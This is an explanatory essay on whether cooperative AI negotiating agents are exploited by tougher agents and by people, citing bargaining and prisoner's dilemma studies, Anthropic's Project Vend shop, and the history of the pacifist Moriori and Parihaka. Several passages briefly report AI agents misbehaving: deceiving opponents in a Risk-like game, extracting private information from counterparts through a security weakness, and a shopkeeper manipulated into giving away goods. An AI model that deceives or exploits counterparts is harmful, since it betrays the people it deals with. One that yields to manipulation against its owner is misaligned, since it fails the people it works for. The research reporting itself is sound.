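Warm agents closed more deals than cold ones and earned more, even counting failed negotiations. Their counterparts, also agents, rated themselves more satisfied. Dominant agents were more likely to reach an impasse, but when haggling over the price of the chair, they still claimed more than submissive ones, even after accounting for the lost deals.

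Among completed deals, warm agents earned less and dominant agents earned more, but the differences were small. In one regression on completed contracts with several terms, raising warmth from 0 to 100 lowered an agent's result by about 61 points, from a starting level of about 1,800, while raising dominance by the same amount added about 41. Warmth and dominance together explained only about 0.5% of the variation in results.

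Under the scoring rules, an agent that failed to agree on a contract got 500 points, about 1,300 fewer than for a typical deal. On these figures, a warm agent needs to close only about 73% of its negotiations to earn as much as a cold agent that closes 70%. If an impasse had been worth 1,500 points, the warm agent would have needed to close about 87%. Warmth might therefore have been a disadvantage for agents with attractive alternatives to a deal.

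However, an agent can be warm without being conciliatory. The agent "Mr. Nice Guy" scored 95 for warmth and only 25 for dominance. It was instructed to thank its counterpart constantly, but also to offer $0 for the item on sale in some circumstances. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", scored high on both traits. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), it was instructed to put rapport first, but also to use what it learned to get as much value as possible. It closed deals and claimed value effectively. "The Art of the Deal", which was instructed to win by ruthless tactics, struggled because other agents often walked away.

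The results are correlations, since participants chose their own instructions. Warmer agents may have had more careful designers, while the cold ones included an agent told to be the worst negotiator possible. The competition consisted of single encounters, so it didn't test whether goodwill would bring repeat business. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, said that warmth alone wasn't enough and might matter less when one side has very poor alternatives.

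An agent that tricked its counterparts into revealing private information was among the best at claiming value. But it ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction, which also counted toward the overall rankings. Its success depended on a security weakness, so tougher bargaining wouldn't necessarily have protected its victims.

The 157 people who entered both rounds made their second agents less warm and more dominant, on average, after seeing how their first agents had done. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that competitive pressure may explain the change. If so, firms might also choose tougher agents because they expect them to win, even where friendlier agents earn more.

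### A more demanding player in a strategy game

Changing an agent's instructions and comparing the results gives better evidence of cause than comparing agents designed by different people. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cooperate to Compete*, using a simplified version of the board game Risk. Four players compete for 12 territories. Each has a secret pair of regions to conquer, and the first to hold both wins. Players can negotiate privately, for example by promising not to attack or offering troops, but nothing forces them to keep their promises.

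The agents used six models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. When the researchers told agents to propose deals that favored themselves, their win rate rose from 22.2% to 30.9%, or about 14 more wins in 162 games. Tough bargaining usually loses some deals, but these agents closed 95.1% of their negotiations, compared with 93.9% before. The share closed without a counteroffer fell from 68.5% to 51.5%.

One likely reason is that a player that accepted a bad deal could break it later, whereas a buyer who signs a bad contract usually has to pay. The scoring also favored toughness, since only one player could win and a deal that helped both sides equally could still leave a player behind.

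Asking for more while also offering more worked equally well. Agents instructed to seek more troops from opponents also won 30.9% of their games. They received almost twice as many promises of support, 0.555 per deal instead of 0.286, but they also made more, 0.525 per deal instead of 0.356. This resembles conditional conciliation, since the agents gave their partners more help but made sure to get help in return.

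Encouraging deception raised the win rate to 32.7%, while preventing negotiation lowered it to 12.3%. A tough agent that refused to bargain would probably do much worse than a soft one. Three of the five changes tested were successful, but the evidence for each was only moderately strong (p-values between 0.017 and 0.041), so the exact size of the benefit from toughness is uncertain.

### Aggressive instructions in a market for real goods

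Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents trade the real belongings of 69 employees. Each employee got $100 to spend, and Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy or sell, their price limits and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The agents then traded without consulting anyone. In the market whose deals were honored, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for goods such as a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. The researchers also ran three other versions of the market for comparison.

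Some employees wanted their agents to bargain hard, while others wanted to seem nice to their coworkers. Agents with aggressive instructions weren't significantly more or less likely to sell an item. They sold items for about $6 more, but the employees they represented had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Adjusting for asking prices reduced the difference to about $1, which wasn't statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid about 56 cents more than others, which also wasn't a significant difference.

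These results don't rule out a benefit from toughness. The p-value for aggressive buyers was 0.778, which implies a 95% confidence interval from paying about $3.30 less per item to paying about $4.50 more. The median item sold for $12, so the experiment could easily have missed a worthwhile saving. Adjusting for asking prices may also remove part of the effect of toughness, because a high opening demand is one of the main ways to be tough. But sellers with higher asking prices may have had better things to sell. Employees chose their agents' style, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

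### Softness or lack of skill?

The choice of model had a clearer effect than the instructions. In two of the four markets, Anthropic randomly gave each employee either Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, sellers using Opus earned $2.68 more on average than those using Haiku, and buyers using Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences were around 12% to 13% of the average price, which was about $20. Opus users also completed about two more deals each.

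Tough negotiators usually give up some deals in return for better terms. Opus got more deals as well as better terms, which suggests that it was more skillful, not just tougher.

Some of Haiku's losses began before anyone put pressure on it. Haiku asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and got $35, while Opus asked $60 and got $65 because buyers competed. Haiku lost money here partly because it set a low price, which isn't exploitation. Other deals may have involved exploitation. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but the two groups may have been buying different items.

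The employees didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of deals at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 those from Haiku, which could easily be due to chance. This weakens the argument that customers will drop agents that bargain badly, though a firm that buys the same part every week would probably notice sooner than someone who sells a used bicycle once.

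In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran a larger test of how capability affects bargaining, with more than 30 models and over 5,000 games. The agents divided items, negotiated treaties or agreed on shared budgets. More capable models created more value for both sides together, but they also took more from weaker counterparts. Differences in capability mattered less in treaty negotiations, and giving models more computing power to reason before answering didn't reliably improve their results. A weak agent may therefore lose heavily to a strong one even if it has no tendency to concede.

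Understanding the counterpart isn't enough either. In the earlier Salesforce car negotiations, sellers did worse when they knew the buyer's priorities. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found the same in a similar experiment in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. The agents' written reasoning showed that they understood the other side's priorities early, but informed sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without getting enough in return. The opening price influenced the final agreement much more than either side's actual priorities did.

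This could be conciliation or incompetence. To test whether a simple rule would help, the researchers made agents name something to ask for in return before each concession. Individual offers then looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. The agents apparently had trouble following a plan over several rounds, as well as a habit of giving things away. Telling such an agent to be tougher might make it refuse good trades as well as bad ones.

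In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also found that calculation can matter more than style. Groups of three traded colored chips over nine turns. Every player valued green chips at 50 cents and had private values between 10 cents and $1 for the other colors. The researchers compared 216 people with language models and with "Bayesian" programs, which estimated other players' values from their responses and then proposed the most profitable trade that someone would probably accept, given those estimates.

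The Bayesian programs made aggressive offers and had many rejected, yet their groups gained the most. In the simplest version of the game, they reached 74% of the maximum gain. GPT-4o did about as well as people, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. The language models often conceded too much, sometimes offering five chips for one or proposing trades that left them worse off. The 2026 version of the study found a similar contrast with several frontier models.

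But these results don't show that aggressive programs would beat soft ones. Each group contained only one kind of player, and the results measure the total gain of all three, so no player could raise the score just by taking more from the others. A proposer whose offer was rejected lost a turn, but the game continued. The Bayesian programs' main advantage may have been finding trades that created value, which language models with better arithmetic could also do without becoming more aggressive.

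In *Cooperate to Compete*, the strongest AI player was also among the most accommodating. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a deal in 96% of its negotiations and accepted 79.8% of its deals without a counteroffer, compared with 67.6% for the average agent. It still won 44.6% of its games, about twice the average agent's rate. People won almost as often, at 41.5%, but bargained harder. They accepted 56.3% of deals without a counteroffer and reached a deal in 83.5% of their negotiations, although the paper's introduction gives 73.5%. Gemini may have made up for agreeing easily by using its deals well, including by deceiving opponents in 31.2% of its negotiations.

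But skill doesn't explain everything. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* concludes that more capable models create more value, but that how this value is divided depends heavily on which company made them. This is why Qwen's most capable model could still be a weak seller. Its weakness looks more like a disposition from training than a lack of skill. Training that rewards a model for its share of the surplus can also make it tougher, as happened in the experiment with grocery hagglers.

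If conciliatory agents lose mainly because they are less capable, competition would remove weak models rather than conciliatory ones, and a skilled conciliatory agent might survive. But even a highly capable agent could keep losing until its owner changes how it bargains if the main cause is its conciliatory disposition. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary capability and toughness independently and record how counterparts respond to each combination.

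### Toughness depends on the counterpart

Bargaining against an extremely rigid strategy can show which models give in. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues had nine versions of language models and some simpler programs, including one called Tough, divide items that each side valued differently. In the earlier *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a program of this name never accepts an offer and always proposes a division that gives it the most value. Its counterpart can get only items that Tough doesn't value, or no deal.

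Tough exposed consistent weaknesses in Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o were the hardest to exploit and had the best balance between total gains and fairness. But giving in to a program that will never change isn't necessarily a mistake, as with a fixed extortioner. It becomes harmful when counterparts learn to imitate Tough.

Smithline and colleagues treated the choice of agent as a game, which they call a meta-game. Researchers using this method make agents bargain with one another, put the average results in a table, and then look for an equilibrium in the owners' choices of agent. This is a better guide to which agents competition would favor than a simple ranking, because an agent's success can depend on which other agents people use. For example, two agents that follow Tough's rule never make a deal with each other.

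The earlier break-even example shows how this can limit toughness. Suppose the soft agent still closes 95% of its negotiations for 45% of the surplus, so a tough agent that gets 60% must close 71.25% to earn as much. If the tough agent closes 90% of its negotiations with soft counterparts but only 40% with tough ones, it reaches that rate when 62.5% of counterparts are soft. It earns more than the soft agent only while the share of soft counterparts is above that level, so its advantage disappears as more firms switch to tough agents, much as it does for hawks.

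How agents respond to toughness also depends on its form. Agents in the MIT competition often walked away from "The Art of the Deal", an agent instructed to threaten, lie and make personal attacks. In *Cooperate to Compete*, agents almost always reached a deal with a player that merely asked for more, perhaps because its demands were milder and its deals weren't binding. Insults can lose a deal without improving the terms, so a company might get more by making firm demands in a pleasant tone.

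Toughness may work better against language models than against people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviewed 15 studies that compared the two in strategic games. The models were generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to the game-theoretic equilibrium than people, although few studies measured the size of the difference in comparable ways. An agent that plays the equilibrium can be vulnerable to toughness without being kind. The buyer in the earlier example accepts a final offer of $139 to save $1, whereas a person might refuse it out of anger.

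An agent that can't adjust to its counterpart will have trouble being conditionally conciliatory. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four language models with human negotiators, including in six situations where one side had more bargaining power. People adapted their offers to the situation and to what they inferred about the other side. The models tended to make offers at the extremes of what both sides could accept and to stick to fixed targets, whatever their bargaining power. As a result, a buyer with several other suppliers could concede as much as one with none, and a seller in a weak position could hold out for a price it has no hope of getting.

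## Do people and rival programs exploit machines that keep cooperating?

People in the United States take advantage of cooperative machines more often than of cooperative people, but an experiment in Japan found no clear difference. Rival programs can quickly wipe out a program that always cooperates if they are unlikely to meet it again. When programs interact repeatedly, cooperative ones usually remain competitive, largely because most of them stop cooperating with partners that cheat.

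### Trusting the machine, then taking the money

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (*Algorithm exploitation*, 2021) ran nine online experiments with nearly 2,000 people. Each person played one game, once, with either an anonymous person or an AI agent. In the trust game, the first player can end the game immediately, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then either shares, which gives both players 70 points, or takes 100 points and leaves the first player with nothing. Each point was worth 2 cents.

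Second players shared with 75% of the people who trusted them but with only 34% of the AI agents. They hadn't expected the AI to be selfish, since 83% predicted that it would trust them, compared with 79% for a human partner. Most of the other games showed a smaller gap in the same direction:

| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust (second player)** | 75% | 34% |
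| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 49% | 36% |
| **Chicken** | 69% | 56% |
| **Stag hunt** | 86% | 80% |
| **Reciprocity (last move)** | 43% | 22% |

The stag hunt tested whether people like to beat machines. In this game, defecting against a cooperator leaves the cooperator with nothing but also halves the defector's points, from 100 to 50. Few people defected, and the difference in defection rates between human and AI partners wasn't statistically significant. People seem to have cared more about the money than about beating their partner. In the reciprocity game, where the partner had already taken a risk to be kind, people who exploited an AI felt less guilty than those who exploited a person.

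At these rates, an AI that trusts the second player earns about 24 points on average, less than the 30 it would get by stopping, while a person who does the same earns about 53. An AI trained to maximize its own earnings would therefore learn not to trust people. Karpus and colleagues warn that machines might become less cooperative in this way.

The study compared how people treat machines and other people, though, not how they treat soft and firm machines. Its AI cooperated only as often as people had in the same game. In LMU Munich's announcement of the study, *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* (2021), Ophelia Deroy, a philosopher who worked on it, says people will use a robot selfishly if they realize it will cooperate no matter what. Her claim fits the 1960s experiments with pacifist partners, but this study didn't test it.

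People might also behave better if the AI's losses hurt somebody. In follow-up experiments, participants who were told that the AI earned money for an institution still took advantage of it in the trust game. The researchers didn't test an AI that earned money for a particular person, such as the owner of a small supplier.

*The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments with computerized players, which concluded that people become more selfish with them and try to exploit them. The paper also describes a game in which groups had to avoid a shared loss. When AI agents that had previously succeeded replaced half of each group, the groups didn't succeed more often, but the people in them earned more.

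Culture may matter too. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American participants. In the trust game, Japanese second players shared with 56% of AI agents and 66% of people, which wasn't a significant difference. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated about equally with both. Those who took advantage of an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 in the United States. At the Japanese rate of sharing, an AI that trusted people would earn about 39 points, more than it would by not trusting them.

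Japanese participants may still exploit machines a little. Across both games, 61% of those who knew or expected that an AI partner would cooperate also cooperated, compared with 69% when the partner was human. The sample was too small to rule out a real gap of that size.

### The shopkeeper that gave discounts

Customers could put much more pressure on the machine in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). The company and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where it chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make it misbehave.

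They talked it into many discount codes, and other customers then used the codes to get their own prices lowered. It gave away several items, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. According to Anthropic, one employee asked why it offered staff a 25% discount when staff made up 99% of its customers. It praised the point and later announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

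The shop lost money, though not only because the model gave in to customers. The model ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, and it priced metal cubes below cost because it hadn't checked what they were worth. But Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. If so, the habit of pleasing users carried over to customers whose interests conflicted with the shop's.

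For the second phase, Anthropic switched the shopkeeper to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5. The shopkeeper could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. It also had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic added another AI as the shop's chief executive, to set targets and restrain the shopkeeper's generosity.

Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. After the chief executive arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses, so a firm may gain little by having one lenient agent supervise another.

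Anthropic gives more credit to the required checks. Like the price limit in the earlier purchasing example, they restricted the agent's concessions without changing its disposition. But the company changed many things at once, and its employees had begun to tire of asking for deals, so the effect of any one change is unclear.

The shopkeeper was also still easy to fool. One employee convinced it, without evidence, that a colleague had won an election to become the business's chief executive. Anthropic also let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the system, and the reporters found ways to get free goods.

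### When the next round is unlikely

Rival programs may have reason to cooperate if they are likely to meet again, even though they don't feel guilt. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) tested this in seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments. Most began with two copies each of two language models and ten classic programs, including tit-for-tat. After each phase, high scorers gained copies and low scorers lost them. The models were given the probability that a match would end after each round.

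In one tournament, each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round. The 25% chance of continuing was half of what tit-for-tat needs to deter constant defection. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini still cooperated in 95.7% of its moves, and it had died out by the third of five phases. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2.2% of its moves and grew from two copies to 16 in a final population of 24. The other eight were copies of a tit-for-tat variant that starts by defecting.

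The two models' average scores were close, at 2.171 points per move for GPT-4o mini and 2.207 for Gemini. These averages probably understate Gemini's early advantage, because GPT-4o mini played only while cooperators remained, whereas Gemini went on to face opponents that nearly always defected. The selection rule was also harsh, since it squared each player's score relative to the average, and a player with only two copies could disappear after one or two bad phases.

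Cooperative models did much better when the chance of ending was 10%. Against the classic programs, GPT-4o mini grew from two copies to three while Gemini stayed at two. A separate tournament pitted three language models against a program that moved at random, which died out, and a "Bayesian" program that tried to infer its opponent's strategy:

| Player | Cooperated right after a partner took advantage of it | Copies at start | Copies at end |
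|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3 Haiku** | 63% | 4 | 5 |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 47% | 4 | 3 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 9% | 4 | 6 |
| **Bayesian program** | 4% | 4 | 6 |

By the earlier formula, an agent with a 90% chance of another round can safely forgive about 26% of defections. Claude and GPT-4o mini both forgave far more than that. They probably survived because all three language models cooperated in over 92% of their moves, which left few defections to forgive. The more forgiving of the two ended with only two more copies than the other, which was slightly less forgiving. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, so this difference could easily be chance, and they used small models that were already dated.

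### Populations of aggressive and cooperative strategies

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, ran many more simulations. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, some aggressive, some cooperative and some neutral. GPT-4o turned these into programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds. The cooperative strategies mostly resembled tit-for-tat, so they were conditionally conciliatory. With GPT-4o's basic strategies, the row player's average points per round were:

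| | Against aggressive | Against cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| **Aggressive** | 1.81 | 2.09 |
| **Cooperative** | 1.55 | 3.00 |

Aggressive agents earn more than cooperative ones when the two meet, 2.09 to 1.55, but cooperative agents earn much more with each other. A lone cooperative agent in an aggressive population would still earn less than the others, 1.55 to their 1.81.

The researchers then set up populations of 12 agents. They repeatedly replaced a random agent with a copy of another, favoring high scorers, until only one attitude was left. An attitude with no advantage should take over about as often as its starting share. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 Mini and two Gemini models. Depending on the model and the prompt, aggressive agents took over in these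 shares of the runs:

| Aggressive agents at start | Moves that went wrong | Expected by chance | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4 of 12** | None | 33% | 4–19% | 2–27% |
| **4 of 12** | 10% | 33% | 15–37% | 14–40% |
| **8 of 12** | None | 67% | 35–66% | 12–65% |
| **8 of 12** | 10% | 67% | 41–63% | 52–77% |

Without errors, selection worked against aggression in almost every case. The main exception was with GPT-4o's basic strategies, where aggressive agents took over in 66% of runs when they started with eight of the 12 places. This happened because aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents all averaged about 1.94 points per round in that starting population, so none had an advantage.

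Errors helped aggressive agents. Willis and colleagues suggest that accidental defections make deliberate ones harder to recognize, which weakens the case for retaliating. Late payments and lost messages might make a supplier's cheating harder to detect in the same way.

Asking a model to criticize and rewrite its strategies also tended to help the aggressive ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it raised their takeover rate from 12% to 59% when they started in the majority. But the rewritten aggressive strategies were less harsh. Two agents using them averaged 2.43 points per round with each other, up from 1.00, which is possible only if they cooperate much of the time.

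Larger populations may behave differently. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that a later study by Willis's team, with hundreds of agents and a different form of selection, found that newer models led to worse outcomes for the group.

### Cooperation changes between versions

A counterpart can't safely assume that a company's next model will be as cooperative as its last. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 Nano's 1.5%, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. The contrast between a cooperative OpenAI model and an exploitative Google one may therefore be out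 of date.

Some models cooperate only while their partner can still retaliate. In ten-round matches, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds, so a partner could exploit it by defecting then. The loss would be small, because cooperating with a defector in the last round earns 0 points instead of the 1 point for defecting, and the first nine rounds can earn up to 27.

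Affonso also found that more cooperative models didn't demand less when they bargained with other models, so a high cooperation rate is weak evidence that a model will concede on price.

A model's cooperation rate can depend on details that shouldn't matter. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, multiplied every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma by the same number, which leaves the best choices unchanged. Across 10,000 games, the scaling substantially changed how often five commercial models cooperated, sometimes in opposite directions, and the effect varied with the prompt's language. When all the payoffs were 1 or less, every model cooperated more after the instruction "You are selfish" than after "You are cooperative".

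### Acting on distrust

Conditional conciliation requires an agent to notice a bad partner and then treat it differently. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) found that language models are much better at the first step than the second. Five agents negotiated 20 projects in a row, and each deal needed four votes. One agent had the secret goal of making every negotiation fail. After each project, the others rated how much they trusted one another, and only these ratings carried over to the next.

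By the fifth project in the main version, agents ranked the saboteur least trustworthy in at least 82.5% of ratings. But the ratings didn't significantly increase the number of deals. Every project had a deal that all four honest agents could accept, yet some of these agents rejected such deals because they assumed the saboteur's opposition already meant the deals couldn't pass.

In a version with fewer hard bargainers, explicit instructions on how to use the ratings raised Grok 4.1 Fast's agreement rate from 45.5% to as much as 68.5%. With the same instructions but random ratings, the rate reached only 55.5%, so much of the gain seems to have come from ratings that identified which partners to distrust. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained less, even though it often judged its partners more accurately.

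The saboteur's goal was to have no deal, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would resist a partner seeking a larger share. Some models might not resist such a partner. When GPT-5.4 Mini negotiated without reasoning first and without trust ratings, it reached a deal 99.5% of the time, but in about two-thirds of cases an agent accepted terms that were worse for it than no deal.

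## What happened to pacifist societies with aggressive neighbours?

Some pacifist societies have lost nearly everything to an aggressive neighbor, while others have lasted for centuries. Those that lasted could usually move away or had a stronger protector. The best-known victims, the Moriori of the Chatham Islands, had neither. But armed societies have often disappeared too, and the historical record is a poor guide to how often pacifism fails.

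### Nunuku's law

The Moriori are a Polynesian people whose islands lie 767 km south-east of mainland New Zealand. According to their traditions, migrants brought an old feud with them, and killing and cannibalism broke out. A chief named Nunuku-whenua, who was related to both sides, came between the fighters and ordered them to stop. According to the Moriori's own account in the New Zealand Government's *Deed of Settlement of Historical Claims* (2020), men could still fight with wooden staffs as thick as two thumbs, but they had to stop as soon as anyone drew blood. He also cursed anyone who disobeyed: "may your bowels rot".

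Each generation of Moriori renewed the promise. A father took the old weapons down from an altar, explained to his son that they could kill, and had him put them back. The Moriori enforced the law among themselves by ostracizing the few people known to have broken it.

Accounts differ on how long the peace lasted. Davis and Solomon's entry on the Moriori in Te Ara, New Zealand's online encyclopedia, gives 600 years, and the deed gives 500. But the entry also mentions research dating the Moriori's arrival to about 1500, which would leave little more than three centuries before the invasion of 1835. Even that is a long time for nine tribes with about 2,000 members to live without war. They had plenty of food, few differences in rank and, for most of that time, no contact with outsiders. Their long peace is good evidence that a ban on killing can work within a society, but little evidence of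 how such a society would fare next to an aggressive one.

In 1791 the crew of a British ship shot a Moriori man in a misunderstanding over fishing nets. The elders decided that their own people were partly to blame and devised a ritual for greeting visitors. Seal hunters soon arrived, wiped out the seals that the Moriori relied on for food and clothing, and brought diseases to which the islanders had no immunity.

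### The invasion of 1835

The invaders were two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, that had themselves lost their homes to stronger neighbors. Other Māori had driven them out of Taranaki, on the North Island, according to *Te Manutukutuku* (2001), a newsletter from the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates breaches of New Zealand's 1840 treaty with Māori. They then settled near Wellington, where they were again under threat. According to the New Zealand Parliament's *Moriori Claims Settlement Act 2021* (2021), they had heard that the Chatham Islands were attractive and believed that the Moriori would offer little resistance. A reputation for not resisting can therefore attract aggressors that might otherwise have gone elsewhere.

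About 900 people made the crossing on a British ship. According to Te Ara's *Chatham Islands*, about 470 landed on November 17, 1835, and about 430 more on December 5. Most of the first group were sick after an overcrowded voyage with too little food and water, and the Moriori nursed them back to health. For the 18 days between the landings, about 1,600 Moriori shared the islands with fewer than 500 newcomers, but the Moriori didn't know what the newcomers intended.

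The newcomers then began to walk across the land to claim it, as was their custom. They killed the few Moriori who resisted. In early 1836 about 1,000 Moriori met at Te Awapātiki and debated for three days. The younger men wanted to fight, arguing that they outnumbered the invaders two to one. The elders Torea and Tapata replied that Nunuku's law was a covenant with their gods. The council decided to offer peace and share the land. When the Moriori returned to their villages, the invaders attacked them.

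The invaders killed about 300 people, roughly one-sixth of the population, and enslaved the rest. The Moriori killed none of them.

Nobody can know whether resistance would have worked. The Moriori had the larger numbers, but by the time of the council the first arrivals had recovered. The invaders also had muskets and recent experience of war, while the Moriori had never fought one. Still, a failed defense could hardly have ended much worse. The recorded population, from several different counts, was:

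| Year | Moriori population |
|---|---|
| **1835** | About 1,600 |
| **1848** | Under 300 |
| **1861** | 160 |
| **1862** | 101 |
| **1870** | Just under 100 |
| **1901** | 31 still on the islands |

Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863, of which the initial killings account for about a fifth. Others were killed later by their captors, or died from introduced diseases or from what the Moriori called *kongenge*, or despair. The captors also forbade the Moriori to marry or have children, which kept the population from recovering. Nobody intervened to end the slavery, and it increased the losses, though disease would have killed some Moriori even without an invasion.

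### Help that came too late

The British government could have protected the Moriori. In 1836 James Busby, its representative in New Zealand, warned the authorities in New South Wales that the expedition would probably end in the islanders' "extermination or enslavement", but they did nothing. Britain had already abolished slavery in most of its colonies when it annexed the islands in 1842, but it didn't station an official there until 1855.

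From 1857 the Moriori wrote to the government asking for their freedom and their land. In 1862, thirty elders signed a 131-page petition that listed the dead by name, with one cross beside those who had died of despair or other causes and two beside those the invaders had killed and eaten. Slavery officially ended the next year. The Waitangi Tribunal later found that the government could have intervened earlier and that many people died because it did not.

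In 1870 a court decided who owned the islands. Most of the invaders had gone back to Taranaki by then, leaving about 20 Māori and just under 100 Moriori. Toenga, of Ngāti Mutunga, testified that his people had taken the land according to custom and killed some of those who ran away. "We kept the people for ourselves," he said. The Moriori argued that they had inherited the land and had kept their ancient law of peace.

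The judge gave particular weight to conquests before 1840 and awarded over 97% of the main island to Māori. The Moriori received 4,100 of about 190,000 acres. The Tribunal later wrote that it hadn't been clear which custom the court should apply, the Māori "right by arms" or the Moriori "right by peace". The court rewarded the conquerors even though most had left, and many Moriori had to leave because they had too little land to live on.

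### The return of the Moriori

For much of the twentieth century, New Zealand's schools taught that the Moriori were an inferior race that had died out. Many people believed the last Moriori was Tommy Solomon, a farmer who died in 1933. In fact there were many other descendants, but some hid their ancestry and others didn't know about it.

A television documentary began a revival in 1980. The Moriori filed a claim with the Waitangi Tribunal in 1988, and its 2001 report supported them. They signed a settlement in 2020, which became law the next year and included an apology, the return of some land and NZ$18 million. RNZ's *Treaty of Waitangi settlement for Moriori completed as bill passes final reading* quotes their chief negotiator, Māui Solomon, who said it had taken 159 years, counting from the 1862 petition. (Solomon also co-wrote the Te Ara entry, so that account isn't independent of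 the claim.)

The number of people identifying as Moriori in the census rose from 35 in 1901 to 105 in 1991 and 945 in 2006, then fell to 738 in 2013. Much of the rise reflects people rediscovering or acknowledging their ancestry. Te Tari Whakatau, the government's settlements office, lists 872 adults and 860 children registered with the main Moriori trust. The trust had about NZ$70 million in assets by 2021, according to Waatea News' *Moriori post-settlement steps to revival* (2021).

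The invaders' descendants also have grievances against the government. LiveNews.co.nz's *Advancing Ngāti Mutunga o Wharekauri settlement* (2026) describes a bill that would give them an apology and NZ$18 million. LiveNews.co.nz's *Progressing shared redress between Moriori and Ngāti Mutunga o Wharekauri* (2026) describes another that would give both peoples joint ownership of the bed of the islands' large lagoon. Both bills passed their first reading in September 2026.

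The Moriori and Ngāti Mutunga still disagree about the past. Ngāti Mutunga objected to the historical account in the New Zealand Parliament's *Moriori Claims Settlement Bill*, but the committee examining the bill judged the account an accurate summary of what the Moriori and the government had agreed.

The Moriori still uphold Nunuku's law of peace, despite their defeat. But their recovery depended on courts and a parliament that no longer accepted conquest as a valid claim to land, and it came too late to help the people who had chosen not to fight.

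### Resisting without killing at Parihaka

People who refuse to kill can still resist. The village of Parihaka, in Taranaki, put up determined, nonviolent resistance to New Zealand's colonial government. Its leaders, Te Whiti-o-Rongomai and Tohu Kākahi, founded it in the 1860s as a refuge for people who had lost their land through war and confiscation.

In 1879 the government began surveying nearby land that it had nominally confiscated years earlier but that Māori still used. Te Whiti's followers plowed it up. *Unsettling*, a newsletter on New Zealand history, reports about 200 arrests by August. The next year, according to the Parihaka community's own history, villagers blocked roads, pulled up survey pegs and escorted surveyors out of the district. Parliament passed laws that let the government hold protesters without trial, and the government sent hundreds to prisons on the South Island,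 where they had to work on building projects.

On November 5, 1881, about 1,600 armed police and volunteers marched on the village. W. B. Messenger, an officer who took part, recalled in 1918 that the older people wanted peace but many young men wanted to fight, and that a single shot could have started a battle. The elders' view prevailed, as it had in the Moriori council. NZETC, a digital library, reproduces Messenger's account.

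The troops arrested or drove away most of the villagers and demolished much of the village. NZHistory's *Invasion of pacifist settlement at Parihaka* adds that an inquiry in the 1920s heard that soldiers had raped women there. The government held Te Whiti and Tohu for 16 months without trial. But the villagers rebuilt Parihaka, and according to NZHistory, plowing protests continued into the 1890s.

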